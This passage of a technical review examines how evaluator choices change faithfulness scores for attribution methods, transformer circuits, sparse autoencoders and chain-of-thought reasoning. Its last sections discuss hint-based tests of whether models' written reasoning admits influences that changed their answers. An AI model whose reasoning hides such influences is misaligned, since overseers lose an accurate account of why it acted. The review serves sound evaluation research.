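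If a ranking reverses only when the claim changes, both results can be correct. The author should then state the narrower finding, such as "removing the features that A ranks highest lowers the output more", instead of calling A more faithful. Finding out whether a few features are enough to support a prediction requires a different test. When one method does worse on every claim, as LIME nearly did on the images in LATEC, the choice of claim matters much less.

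Averaging over metrics helps if they measure the same quantity with independent errors. If they test different claims, the average depends on how many metrics of each kind the evaluator includes. Five of the eleven faithfulness metrics in LATEC remove the most important features first, and only one, insertion, restores features. If method A beats method B on all five removal metrics and B beats A on insertion, their average ranks over these six are 1.17 and 1.83. With one removal metric and one insertion metric, they tie at 1.5. Klein and colleagues argue that a large and varied set of metrics reduces the risk of selection bias, and they report the variation in ranks alongside the average. Even Expected Gradients, which they recommend as a first choice in many situations, ranked anywhere from first to 11th on the eleven faithfulness metrics for images.

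## Choosing settings to favour one method

If several defensible settings give different rankings, an author can report the setting that favours a preferred method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) demonstrated this in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They compared three attribution methods on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, using the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature subsets. The two columns differ only in what replaced the deleted pixels.

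| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Saliency ranks first when the replacement is noise, and LRP ranks first when it is blur. Both replacements are common in published work, so neither column would look unusual in a paper.

### Two searches over 18 settings

Wickstrøm and colleagues treat the choice of settings as an optimisation problem. Let F(e, a) be the score of explanation e under settings a, and let A be the set of settings that other researchers would accept. One search raises a single method's score:

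maximise F(e, a) over all a in A.

The other widens the lead of a favoured method m over its rivals m′:

maximise F(eₘ, a) − Σ F(eₘ′, a) over all a in A.

Both formulas assume that a higher score is better. Since a lower deletion area is better, the signs have to be reversed for these experiments.

The set A contained 18 settings, which combined three step sizes, three replacements (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blur), and normalisation of the attribution scores on or off. The steps were 14, 28 or 56 pixels for small images and 112, 224 or 448 for ImageNet. The base setting was the middle step size with uniform noise and no normalisation. The experiments used 1,000 images each from MNIST and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), 500 chest X-rays from PneumoniaMNIST, and 100 ImageNet photographs.

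The 18 settings probably amount to nine different tests, unless the normalisation also took absolute values. The usual ways of normalising attribution scores keep the pixels in the same order and so leave the deletion curve unchanged.

### How larger steps lower the score

Much of the apparent gain from searching for a better single-method score comes from the way the area is calculated. LRP's score fell from 25.20 to 7.86 on MNIST and from 129.61 to 41.48 on ImageNet.

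An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so steps of 14, 28 and 56 pixels give curves with 56, 28 and 14 points. The published scores behave like areas computed with every step one unit wide, so fewer steps give a smaller area. A curve with 28 points has 27 gaps between them, and one with 14 points has 13. Multiplying the base scores of LRP, saliency and KernelSHAP by 13/27 gives 12.13, 9.74 and 11.53. The published scores when the search favoured KernelSHAP on MNIST were 12.07, 9.72 and 11.53, so the search seems only to have doubled the step size.

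Larger steps shrink the area whichever replacement is used, so a search for the lowest score will almost always choose the largest steps. On MNIST, larger steps alone would account for about 13 of the 17 points that LRP gained. The other 4 presumably came from a different replacement, and only those 4 could reflect a change in how the model responded.

The same ImageNet curve probably counts as a large improvement for LRP in one table and as a setback in another. LRP's best score in the single-method search was 41.48, and its score when the search favoured saliency was 167.14. Converting the second figure from 448 points to 112 gives 41.50. Dividing each area by the number of steps would have removed this discrepancy.

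Wickstrøm and colleagues warn readers not to compare the improved scores between methods, because each method may have reached its best score under different settings.

### Which rankings changed

The second search compares all three methods under the same settings, so changing the unit cannot affect which one ranks first. The table shows which method ranked first in each case.

| Dataset | Base setting | Favouring LRP | Favouring saliency | Favouring KernelSHAP |
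|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

The favoured method already led in four of the twelve searches, and the search moved it into first place in three of the other eight. Searching never changed the winner on ImageNet, although it cut saliency's lead over KernelSHAP from 3% to less than 1%.

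Saliency, KernelSHAP and LRP could each rank first on PneumoniaMNIST, depending on the settings, but two of the wins were narrow. Saliency beat KernelSHAP by 19.61 to 19.99 in one search (lower is better) and lost by 19.95 to 19.55 in another, and the tables give no margins of error. LRP's change from first to last is more convincing, because it scored about 26 in both of these searches.

The size of a lead also depends on the number of steps. When the search favoured saliency on MNIST, its lead over LRP grew from 4.96 to 9.84, but that is what halving the step size would do to the original curves. In five of the twelve searches, every score is within 1% of what the base curves would give with a different number of steps. (For two of these, on FashionMNIST, this holds only if KernelSHAP's base score is 18.28. The paper gives it as 18.28 in one table and 21.45 in three others.)

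The results do not quite match the printed formula either. If the formula's sign were reversed, the base setting would beat the setting reported for KernelSHAP on both MNIST and ImageNet. The scores are more consistent with a search that maximises the total of the favoured method's leads over each rival, because all twelve results improve on the base setting by that measure.

Three successes in eight may understate what a determined author could achieve, because the setting that gives a method its largest total lead may not rank it first. On FashionMNIST, the search for LRP chose a setting where LRP beat KernelSHAP by 6.00 but lost to saliency by 0.67. Another setting might have put LRP narrowly first. The paper's average ranks over all the settings, which it proposes as a remedy, also suggest that more successes were possible. KernelSHAP has the best average rank on FashionMNIST and LRP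 has the best on ImageNet, but the search for each method did not put it first on that dataset.

### Selection without a search

An author could find the MNIST reversal just by trying noise and then blur. Suppose two methods are equally good and each setting is equally likely to favour either. With one setting fixed in advance, the author's method wins half the time. If the author tries three settings and reports the best, it wins with probability 1 − (½)³ = 87.5%, provided the settings give independent results. Real settings give related results, so the true figure would be lower, but a few casual tries can still produce most of the advantage of a systematic search.

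The author may also have a good reason for trying each setting. Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, runs pixel flipping by default with one feature per step, a black baseline and normalised scores. An author who accepts these defaults has not selected anything. But MNIST digits have black backgrounds, where replacing a pixel with black may change nothing. A careful author would therefore switch to another baseline, and would have several to choose from. The results become biased if the author keeps looking for faults in the test when the new method loses but stops when it wins. Gelman and Loken argued that this kind of bias can arise in statistical tests without an intention to mislead, and the same applies here.

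Nobody knows how often either kind of selection happens. Wickstrøm and colleagues show that manipulation is possible, but they do not show that anyone has done it. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) cites a 2012 survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting, and remarks that a similar survey would be easy to conduct in machine learning. The 67% figure is a reason to run that survey, but it is not an estimate for people who evaluate explanations.

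Published papers are unlikely to show whether a setting was chosen to favour one method. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines explanations that describe how an input would have to change to get a different decision. It concludes that shared code and reproducible results do not rule out cherry-picking, because the authors may have tried other runs and left them out. Conversely, a ranking that reverses under another setting is not evidence of misconduct, because an author who fixed the setting before seeing any results could have published the same table.

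### Fitting the explanation to the metric

A researcher can search for the explanation that scores best on a given metric, instead of choosing a metric that suits an explanation. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) say that an explanation "solves" a metric if no other explanation of the same input scores higher. Occlusion already solves one common metric, the correlation between the words' attribution scores and the fall in output when each word is removed alone. Occlusion uses those falls as its scores, so the correlation is always 1.

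Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts a metric as a measure of quality would use an explanation when they could find one that scores higher. They used beam search to look for the word order with the highest comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, both averaged over every removal step. Edin and colleagues later used a similar search to find the limits of AOPC. On film-review sentences averaging 19 words, Zhou and Shah's search took 4.37 seconds, against 4.75 for LIME. A narrower search took 0.38 seconds and still scored higher than LIME on the same target.

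They also tested the explanations against a known answer. They gave the texts random labels, then planted words or sentences that revealed the label, so that a newly trained model could succeed only by using them. Precision is the share of the planted words that an explanation ranks at the top. The last column below shows the average precision over six versions of this test.

| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Mean precision on planted words |
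|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 0.72 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.218 | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.006 | 0.20 |

The beam search clearly beat LIME on the metric it optimised but was no better at finding the planted words, so its higher score did not mean a more accurate explanation. Optimising the metric did no visible harm here.

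Zhou and Shah discuss the worry that the beam search merely exploits the metric, an instance of Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it). They checked four other metrics, and the beam search did well on average but ranked first on only one, the share of words removed before the predicted class changes. That metric uses the same sequence of deletions as comprehensiveness. They also added random noise to the rankings to test whether the high scores depended on an exact order of words, and the beam search kept its lead even with heavy noise.

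Møller and colleagues apply the same idea to images. They train a second network to rank the pixels of any image so that the classifier stays confident when it sees only the top-ranked ones. They argue that if the insertion and deletion areas measure something desirable, optimising them directly is a principled way to produce explanations. Their method, Ra-NEM, had an insertion area minus deletion area of 0.494, averaged over four classifiers. The next best method averaged 0.455, but over only three of them. Ra-NEM ranked first on three classifiers and fifth on VGG16, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. It can lose on the metric it was trained for because it predicts a ranking for each new image instead of searching for the best one.

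### When the score stops being independent evidence

A high score is normally evidence for a method because the method could have failed the test. If a method was built to maximise the score, a high score mainly shows that the optimisation worked. Zhou and Shah attribute the problem to the information the metric uses. An accuracy test compares a classifier's predictions with labels withheld from the classifier, whereas most faithfulness metrics use only the model and the input. An explanation method has both, so it can calculate its own score in advance. It cannot do this with the planted words because it is not told where they are.

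Møller and colleagues respond to this kind of concern by training with three replacements for removed pixels (blur, zeros and noise) and testing insertion and deletion with different ones. They also compared Ra-NEM with RISE and Integrated Gradients under each replacement on ConvNeXt, and Ra-NEM ranked first every time. However, Ra-NEM had trained with all three, so the test used new images but familiar replacements. Ra-NEM was also the most stable method when a small amount of noise was added to the input. This is separate evidence in its favour, although a stable explanation can still be unfaithful.

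Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, tested whether optimising insertion leads to misleading explanations. Their optimiser got the highest insertion scores on the convolutional networks they tested, but its maps were fragmented. The optimiser could also make a network predict the target class from an entirely black image.

They then checked whether the high scores depended on the computation behind the original prediction:

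1. On the unaltered image, switch off channels (groups of internal features) in a late layer, always choosing the one that lowers the class probability most, until the probability falls below half its original value.
2. Keep those channels off and run the insertion test again.
3. Divide the new insertion score by the original one.

Between 79 and 82% of the optimised insertion score remained, compared with less than half of the original image's probability. The selected pixels therefore raised the output largely through features that mattered less to the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. They reduced it by blocking optimisation steps that would move the network's internal activations further from their original values.

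This is a more serious problem than the one in Zhou and Shah's results, where the optimised explanations were about as accurate as LIME's. The difference may arise because a 19-word sentence offers far fewer ways to exploit a model than an image with tens of thousands of pixels, particularly when the optimiser can also partially fade pixels.

Optimising several metrics at once does not restore independence, and it may not be possible. *DeepFaith* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, one explanation is optimal on ten faithfulness metrics, including deletion and insertion, but those conditions cannot hold for every model. In the earlier redundancy example, f = 0.6 × max(a, b) + 0.4c, the order c, a, b has the best deletion mean (0.40) but an insertion mean of 0.80. The order a, c, b has the best insertion mean (0.87) but a deletion mean of 0.53. The only other orders that match these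 best scores are the same two with a and b swapped, so no order is best on both metrics.

### Changing the model instead

Someone who controls the model can raise a faithfulness score without changing the explanations. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) added a detector that recognises whether a text is complete, contains only the selected words or has had them removed. The system returns the original model's output for complete texts, full confidence in the predicted class when only the selected words remain, and zero confidence in that class when they are missing.

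On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89, while accuracy on complete reviews stayed the same. The score for randomly selected words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME scored with the ordinary model. The manipulation works because a text with a tenth of its words missing, or with only that tenth left, is easy to distinguish from a complete one.

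Researchers or companies can also try ordinary models until one gives the desired explanation. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) names this practice after p-hacking, the selective reporting of statistically significant results. X-hacking works because many models can predict equally well while relying on different features. A company could, for example, keep training loan models until it found an accurate one in which a sensitive feature appeared unimportant.

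Sharma and colleagues tried this on 23 tabular datasets with software that builds and tunes models automatically. They took the most important feature according to a standard model and looked for more accurate models in which SHAP ranked it below the top three. An hour of undirected search found no such models for about a third of the datasets, but for about another third, nearly every more accurate model ranked the feature that low. They also ran a directed search that optimised accuracy and the SHAP scores together, which failed for 20 of the 92 features they targeted. A feature's importance was easier to manipulate when other features carried the same information, because a model could use those instead. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this in practice.

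A faithfulness metric would not detect X-hacking, because the explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model the analyst selected. The reader is misled because the analyst leaves out equally accurate models with different explanations.

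## The same choices in tests of circuits and of written reasoning

Attribution methods trace a model's output to features of its input. Two other kinds of explanation, circuits and chains of thought, concern the steps in between. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers claim performs a particular task, and a chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Researchers score both for faithfulness, and many of the choices that affect deletion and insertion also affect these scores.

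### How ablation tests a circuit

Most language models are transformers, which consist of layers of attention heads and MLPs. Attention heads move information between tokens, while MLPs process each token's information separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that all later components take as input. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one, and a circuit is a subgraph of it.

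The most studied circuit performs indirect object identification in GPT-2, an early language model. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the next word should be "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the circuit by hand in 2023. To test it, they ablated the attention heads outside it and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained:

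Logit difference recovered = [F(correct) − F(incorrect)] / [M(correct) − M(incorrect)] × 100%.

Here M gives a name's logit in the full model and F gives its logit after the ablation. At 100%, the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by as much in the circuit as in the full model. A negative score means that the wrong name has the higher logit in the circuit. Scores above 100% are possible because the ablation can remove components that lower the right name's logit relative to the wrong name's.

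This is a sufficiency test carried out inside the model. Ablating the circuit and keeping everything else would correspond to comprehensiveness.

### Six choices

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define such a test.

- Granularity is how finely the graph divides the model: into layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons or learned features.
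- The component can be a node, an edge or a whole path from input to output. Ablating a node affects every later component that reads it, while ablating an edge affects only one of them. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing paths often takes too much computation.
- The value is what replaces the activation. It can be zero, noise, the mean over a set of prompts, or the activation from a different prompt, which is called resample ablation.
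- Token positions matter if the circuit specifies where in the sentence each component does its work. The test can respect those positions or ignore them.
- The direction is whether the test starts from the ordinary prompt and destroys information, or starts from a corrupted prompt and restores it.
- The set is whether the test alters the circuit or everything outside it.

The value has the same role as the baseline in a test of input features, and granularity resembles the choice between pixels and segments. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same settings.

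Two tests of a circuit can both measure how closely the result matches the full model but differ in which edges can carry information about the prompt. In one, the evaluator runs the ordinary prompt and corrupts every edge outside the circuit, so information about that prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. In the other, the evaluator runs a corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's nodes, so the restored information can also spread along edges outside the circuit.

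### How the replacement value defines the circuit

Suppose a model's output is the product of two internal activations, a and b, and a positive output favours the first of two answers. Activation a is always 3. Activation b is 1 when the first answer is correct and −1 when the second is, and the two cases are equally common. When b = 1, the output is therefore 3. The table shows how much of that output each single-activation circuit recovers when the other activation is ablated.

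| Circuit | Zero | Mean | Resample from a prompt with the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| {b} | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| {a} | 0% | 0% | −100% |

With zero ablation, neither activation recovers anything alone, so the correct circuit is {a, b}. With mean or resample ablation, {b} is a complete circuit, because a is always 3 and so is its replacement. A score can fall below zero, as in the bottom row, because resampling b adds evidence for the wrong answer instead of removing evidence for the right one.

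Miller and colleagues found the same effect in a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew, because its weights were compiled from a short program with a tool called Tracr. At each position in a string, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only the positions of the characters. Positions are the same for every string, so the edge looks unnecessary under resample ablation, which leaves them intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys them.

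An earlier comparison of three automatic circuit-finding methods treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, although all three methods searched with resample ablation or an approximation of it. None fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score edges instead of nodes and treated the resample-ablation circuit as correct. All three methods then recovered it perfectly. The earlier comparison had penalised the methods for leaving out an edge that their ablations could not detect.

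Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For the sentence about John and Mary, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that determines that a name comes next, and mean ablation if the circuit only has to select between the names. The ablation value is therefore part of the claim about the circuit, whereas the choice between grey and blur in a photograph is usually about how best to remove information.

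### The indirect-object circuit under other settings

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by replacing node activations at specified token positions with mean values, and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other settings, some of which gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the scores substantially. When edges were ablated at specified token positions, the median score was well over 100%, even though this version fits the original hypothesis best. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores. Resample ablation also gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. The score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations.

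The order of averaging had a large effect too. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage. Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores. Prompts with a divisor close to zero can dominate this average, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

The scores also varied widely between ordinary prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matched the full model on average but not on many individual prompts. A circuit can average near 100% by scoring well above 100% on half the prompts and well below it on the rest.

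Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One recalls which of three sports a famous player plays. Ablating the whole model with mean values left about 33% accuracy, the same as random guessing. Resample ablation left 0%, because the replacement activations came from a player of a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% with resample ablation, but they do not fault its discoverers for this, who wanted only to locate where the model recalls the fact.

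These experiments show that a score of 87% means little without the settings that produced it. They change the score of one circuit at a time, so they do not show that a setting reverses the ranking of two rival circuits. Miller and colleagues add that researchers who had used a different test might have settled on a different circuit.

### A benchmark with fixed settings

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside language models, fixed many of these choices. Every test replaces activations with those from a counterfactual prompt, and the benchmark supplies the prompts. The output is a logit difference, and the score of a circuit C is

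f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated.

Mueller and colleagues observed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two aims. Some wanted to find the components that help the model do a task, while others wanted to find every component that affects its performance on the task, including those that make it worse. The benchmark therefore has a metric for each aim. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f as the circuit grows from nothing to the whole model, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better.

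CPR and CMD can rank methods differently when circuits outperform the model. Suppose one method's circuits recover 90, 100 and 110% of the model's performance at three equally weighted sizes, and another's recover 140, 150 and 160%. The second method scores better on CPR (1.5 versus 1.0) but worse on CMD (0.5 versus 0.07, where lower is better).

Averaging over circuit sizes avoids choosing a single cut-off, but it still requires choosing how to weight them. The benchmark tests ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and joins the results with straight lines. Circuits with more than 20% of the edges account for 80% of the area, and those with less than 10% account for only a tenth, so the circuits small enough for a person to study hardly affect the score. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the entire model still gets a CMD of 0.75, about what random edges scored.

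The ablation value also matters when researchers search for a circuit. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate how much replacing each edge would change the output, and the replacement can be a mean or a counterfactual activation. The benchmark always tests with counterfactual activations, so it favours circuits found using them, as Mueller and colleagues expected. Counterfactual EAP had a better CMD than mean EAP in all 11 combinations of model and task. Attribution methods gain a similar advantage when their baseline matches the metric's.

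On a small model trained to contain a known circuit, mean EAP did slightly better than counterfactual EAP. The chance that an edge inside the circuit scored higher than one outside it was 0.78 for mean EAP and 0.73 for counterfactual EAP. The gap is narrow and comes from only one model, but this is the only comparison in the benchmark that does not depend on an ablation test.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported both metrics, CPR and CMD, for the same methods in a public competition. Counterfactual EAP had the better CMD in all 11 combinations and the better CPR in nine. One of the two exceptions was indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5.

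| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean EAP | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Counterfactual EAP | 0.26 | 0.15 |

These values cannot describe the same circuits. A CPR of 0.26 means the average distance between f and 1 is at least 0.74, but the reported CMD is 0.15. The benchmark probably selects edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so this difference in selection may partly explain the reversal.

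Later researchers can also choose which of the two metrics to emphasise. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components that count against the answer, and puts its CMD results in an appendix. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for its comparison on the benchmark. Both choices are defensible, and because the benchmark distinguishes the two aims, readers can at least tell what each paper measured.

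### Retests with other ablations

Several recent papers have repeated their own circuit tests with a second ablation value. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), the model had to add one to every sum, and the experiment ablated the attention heads thought to supply the extra one. The model always gave the ordinary sum under zero, mean and prompt-specific ablation. When an effect is this complete, the settings can make little difference.

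Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested circuits for six tasks in five models with zero ablation, then repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. The granularity of the circuits mattered much more. A typical example's circuit shared 88.6% of its components with the circuit for the whole task when circuits were built from whole heads and MLPs, but only 3.9% when they were built from single neurons. Yet the neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks, as ablating a task's own circuit did far more damage than ablating another task's. For the coarser circuits, the average difference in damage was only 0.7 percentage points with one discovery method and 5.4 with another.

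In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits beats all 100 random sets of edges of the same size. But a circuit can beat random edges because it contains components that the model needs for almost any task. Li and Subramani's coarser circuits did more damage than random components on most tasks without being specific to any of them.

The discovery method also affected which circuit was found. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the total number that appear in at least one of them. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between circuits that a single method found for two different tasks.

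Changing the ablation value did alter a ranking in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which looks for attention heads that help a model work in other languages. Scores varied more with zero ablation than with mean ablation. On one model, keeping only a comparison set of heads labelled "Near-zero" preserved the most accuracy in several languages. Ablating that set did much less damage than ablating the proposed circuit, so the two tests gave conflicting results about which heads mattered. The paper suggests that other heads may do the same work or that zero ablation may remove heads that interfere. It uses zero ablation only as a check, partly because its discovery method measures activations relative to their mean.

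Researchers can also choose an ablation because of the circuits it produces. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in early experiments, activation patching made good scores easier to get but led to unsatisfying circuits, while mean ablation led to more complete ones. Choosing mean ablation made the test harder to pass, but the choice still depended on the researchers' impression of what a good circuit looks like.

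### When the reference removes more than the test

A normalised circuit score compares the circuit with a more fully ablated version of the model. This reference can inflate the score if it also removes parts outside the circuit that the circuit test keeps. For example, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests circuits made of MLP neurons. Its circuit test ablates only neurons outside the circuit and leaves all the attention heads and the early layers intact, whereas its reference ablates every head and neuron.

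Suppose the full model scores 10 on some measure, the fully ablated model scores 0, and a proposed circuit scores 9. An empty circuit, with every late neuron ablated but the heads intact, scores 6. The published formula gives the proposed circuit (9 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 90% and the empty circuit 60%. A reference that keeps the heads would give them (9 − 6)/(10 − 6) = 75% and 0%. Both formulas rank circuits in the same model identically, but the 90% counts the heads' contribution as the neurons'.

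### Loss recovered for sparse autoencoders

The same dependence on a reference affects a standard score for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites an activation inside a model as a combination of a few learned features, which researchers hope are easier to interpret. To check how much information survives, they replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines

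Loss recovered = 1 − [L(reconstruction) − L(original)] / [L(zero) − L(original)],

where L(zero) is the loss after setting the activation to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zero scores 0%. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, uses an equivalent formula, as does *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), and both take zero ablation as the reference.

Setting an activation to zero can damage a model badly, which makes the divisor large and pushes scores towards 100%. Replacing the activation with its mean usually does less damage. The table uses invented losses to compare two SAEs that reconstruct activations at different places in a model.

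| | SAE 1 | SAE 2 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.0 | 3.0 | |
| Loss with the reconstruction | 3.2 | 3.1 | SAE 2 |
| Loss with zero ablation | 13.0 | 5.0 | |
| Loss with mean ablation | 5.0 | 4.5 | |
| Loss recovered, zero reference | 98% | 95% | SAE 1 |
| Loss recovered, mean reference | 90% | 93% | SAE 2 |

SAE 1 adds twice as much loss as SAE 2 but gets the higher score with the zero reference, because zero ablation raises the loss so much at its location. Two SAEs at the same location in the same model have the same divisor, so the choice of reference cannot change their order, but it can make the difference between them look negligible. An SAE at the first location that added 0.4 to the loss would score 96% with the zero reference and 80% with the mean.

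*SAEBench* also cautions that small gains in the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction do not necessarily produce better features. It treats this trade-off as a necessary but insufficient test of an SAE.

### Three classifiers for the same written reasoning

A common test of written reasoning adds a misleading hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention that influence. With thousands of texts to check, researchers usually use a program to decide whether each one does.

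Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three such classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning traces from 12 open-weight models. In each trace, the model had changed its answer to match the hint. The table gives the share of traces that each classifier counted as faithful.

| Classifier | What it does | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Searches for 38 patterns of words that refer to a hint | 74.4% |
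| Pipeline | Uses the patterns, then a majority vote of three language models on the remaining traces | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judges whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The 74.4% figure for text patterns is doubtful, because Young's breakdown by hint type implies about 82%. The figures for the other two classifiers are consistent throughout the paper.

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the pipeline, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. Of the 66 pairs of models, 15 changed order. The rank correlation was 0.67, but with only 12 models its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90, so it is much clearer that the rankings differ than how much they differ.

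Most of the disagreement came from particular types of hint. For hints that appeal to someone's opinion, the pipeline counted 97.3% of traces as faithful and Sonnet counted 53.9%. The pipeline alone counted 883 of these traces as faithful, and Sonnet alone counted 2. For hints about how a grader would score the answer, the pipeline counted 80.6% as faithful and Sonnet counted 77.7%.

Young attributes the gap to two meanings of "acknowledge". A model might write that the professor suggested B and that careful analysis also led to B. The pattern search counts this as faithful because the text mentions the hint, while Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because the text presents the analysis as the reason. A mention may be enough for an overseer who only wants a warning that a hint was present, but not for someone who wants to know why the model answered B, since the model gave a different answer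 without the hint.

The disagreement between the two classifiers resembles the dispute over sufficiency and comprehensiveness, where two metrics test different claims. But some of it may be error. Sonnet counted a vague phrase about the "expected format" as a reference to a hint in the question's metadata, which is a generous reading. Young had no human labels for measuring how often either classifier was wrong.

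### Where the analogy with feature removal fails

Adding a hint is an intervention on the input, like removing a feature, and a change in the answer is evidence of its effect. The classifier then labels the content of the text. Switching classifiers does not change the model, its input or its answer, so the choice of classifier has no equivalent of a baseline and cannot create out-of-distribution inputs.

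A text classifier also cannot detect whether the model relied on the reasoning it wrote, a limit Young acknowledges for all three classifiers. A deletion score can mislead because the altered input disrupts the model, but it does measure the model's response. A classifier can label every sentence correctly and still miss an influence that the text omits, unless a separate experiment has revealed it.

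The choices made after measurement are more alike in the two kinds of test. Evaluators of written reasoning also have to set a threshold, average the results and decide which cases to include. Young's test includes only cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. These ranged from 554 for one model to 1,308 for another, so the models' scores are computed on different sets of questions.

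### Keeping only correct answers

Some evaluators score only the traces that led to a correct answer. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, analyse how this changes the result. Let C be 1 if the model's original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if its answer changes appropriately after an intervention. The faithfulness score is the average of A. Restricting it to correct answers changes it by

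Average of A when C = 1, minus average of A overall = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

This is an identity, so it holds for any model and any definition of A. The restriction raises the score if models pass the faithfulness test more often on problems they answer correctly, and it changes nothing if A and C are uncorrelated or if every answer is correct.

Pan and Pan measured how the faithfulness score on arithmetic problems changes when only traces with correct answers are counted. Zhipu AI's language model GLM-5.3 answered 515 of 1,000 problems correctly, passed the faithfulness test on 507, and did both on 299. Its score is therefore 50.7% over all traces and 58.1% (299/515) over the correct ones, a difference of 7.4 percentage points.

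A ranking can reverse when the restriction affects two models differently. To derive the condition, Pan and Pan assume that a model passes the test exactly when it relies on its written reasoning. Let p be the share of problems on which it does so, and let L be its accuracy on those problems divided by its accuracy on the rest. Keeping only correct answers multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by L. If model A relies on its reasoning less often than model B, it still gets the higher score among correct answers when

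L_A / L_B > odds(p_B) / odds(p_A).

Their numerical example involves shortcuts, which are ways of reaching an answer without the written reasoning. Model A has a shortcut on 90% of problems and model B on 1%. A model that uses its reasoning is right 100% of the time with a shortcut and 0.1% without. A model that ignores its reasoning is right 80% of the time with a shortcut and 5% without.

| | Model A | Model B |
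|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness over all traces (p) | 0.450 | 0.700 |
| Accuracy when relying on the reasoning | 0.900 | 0.011 |
| Accuracy otherwise | 0.725 | 0.058 |
| L | 1.24 | 0.19 |
| Faithfulness over correct answers | 0.504 | 0.308 |

The ratio of the L values is 6.5 and the ratio of the odds is 2.9, so the condition holds and the ranking reverses. Model B ranks lower because its reasoning usually leads to wrong answers, which the restriction excludes.

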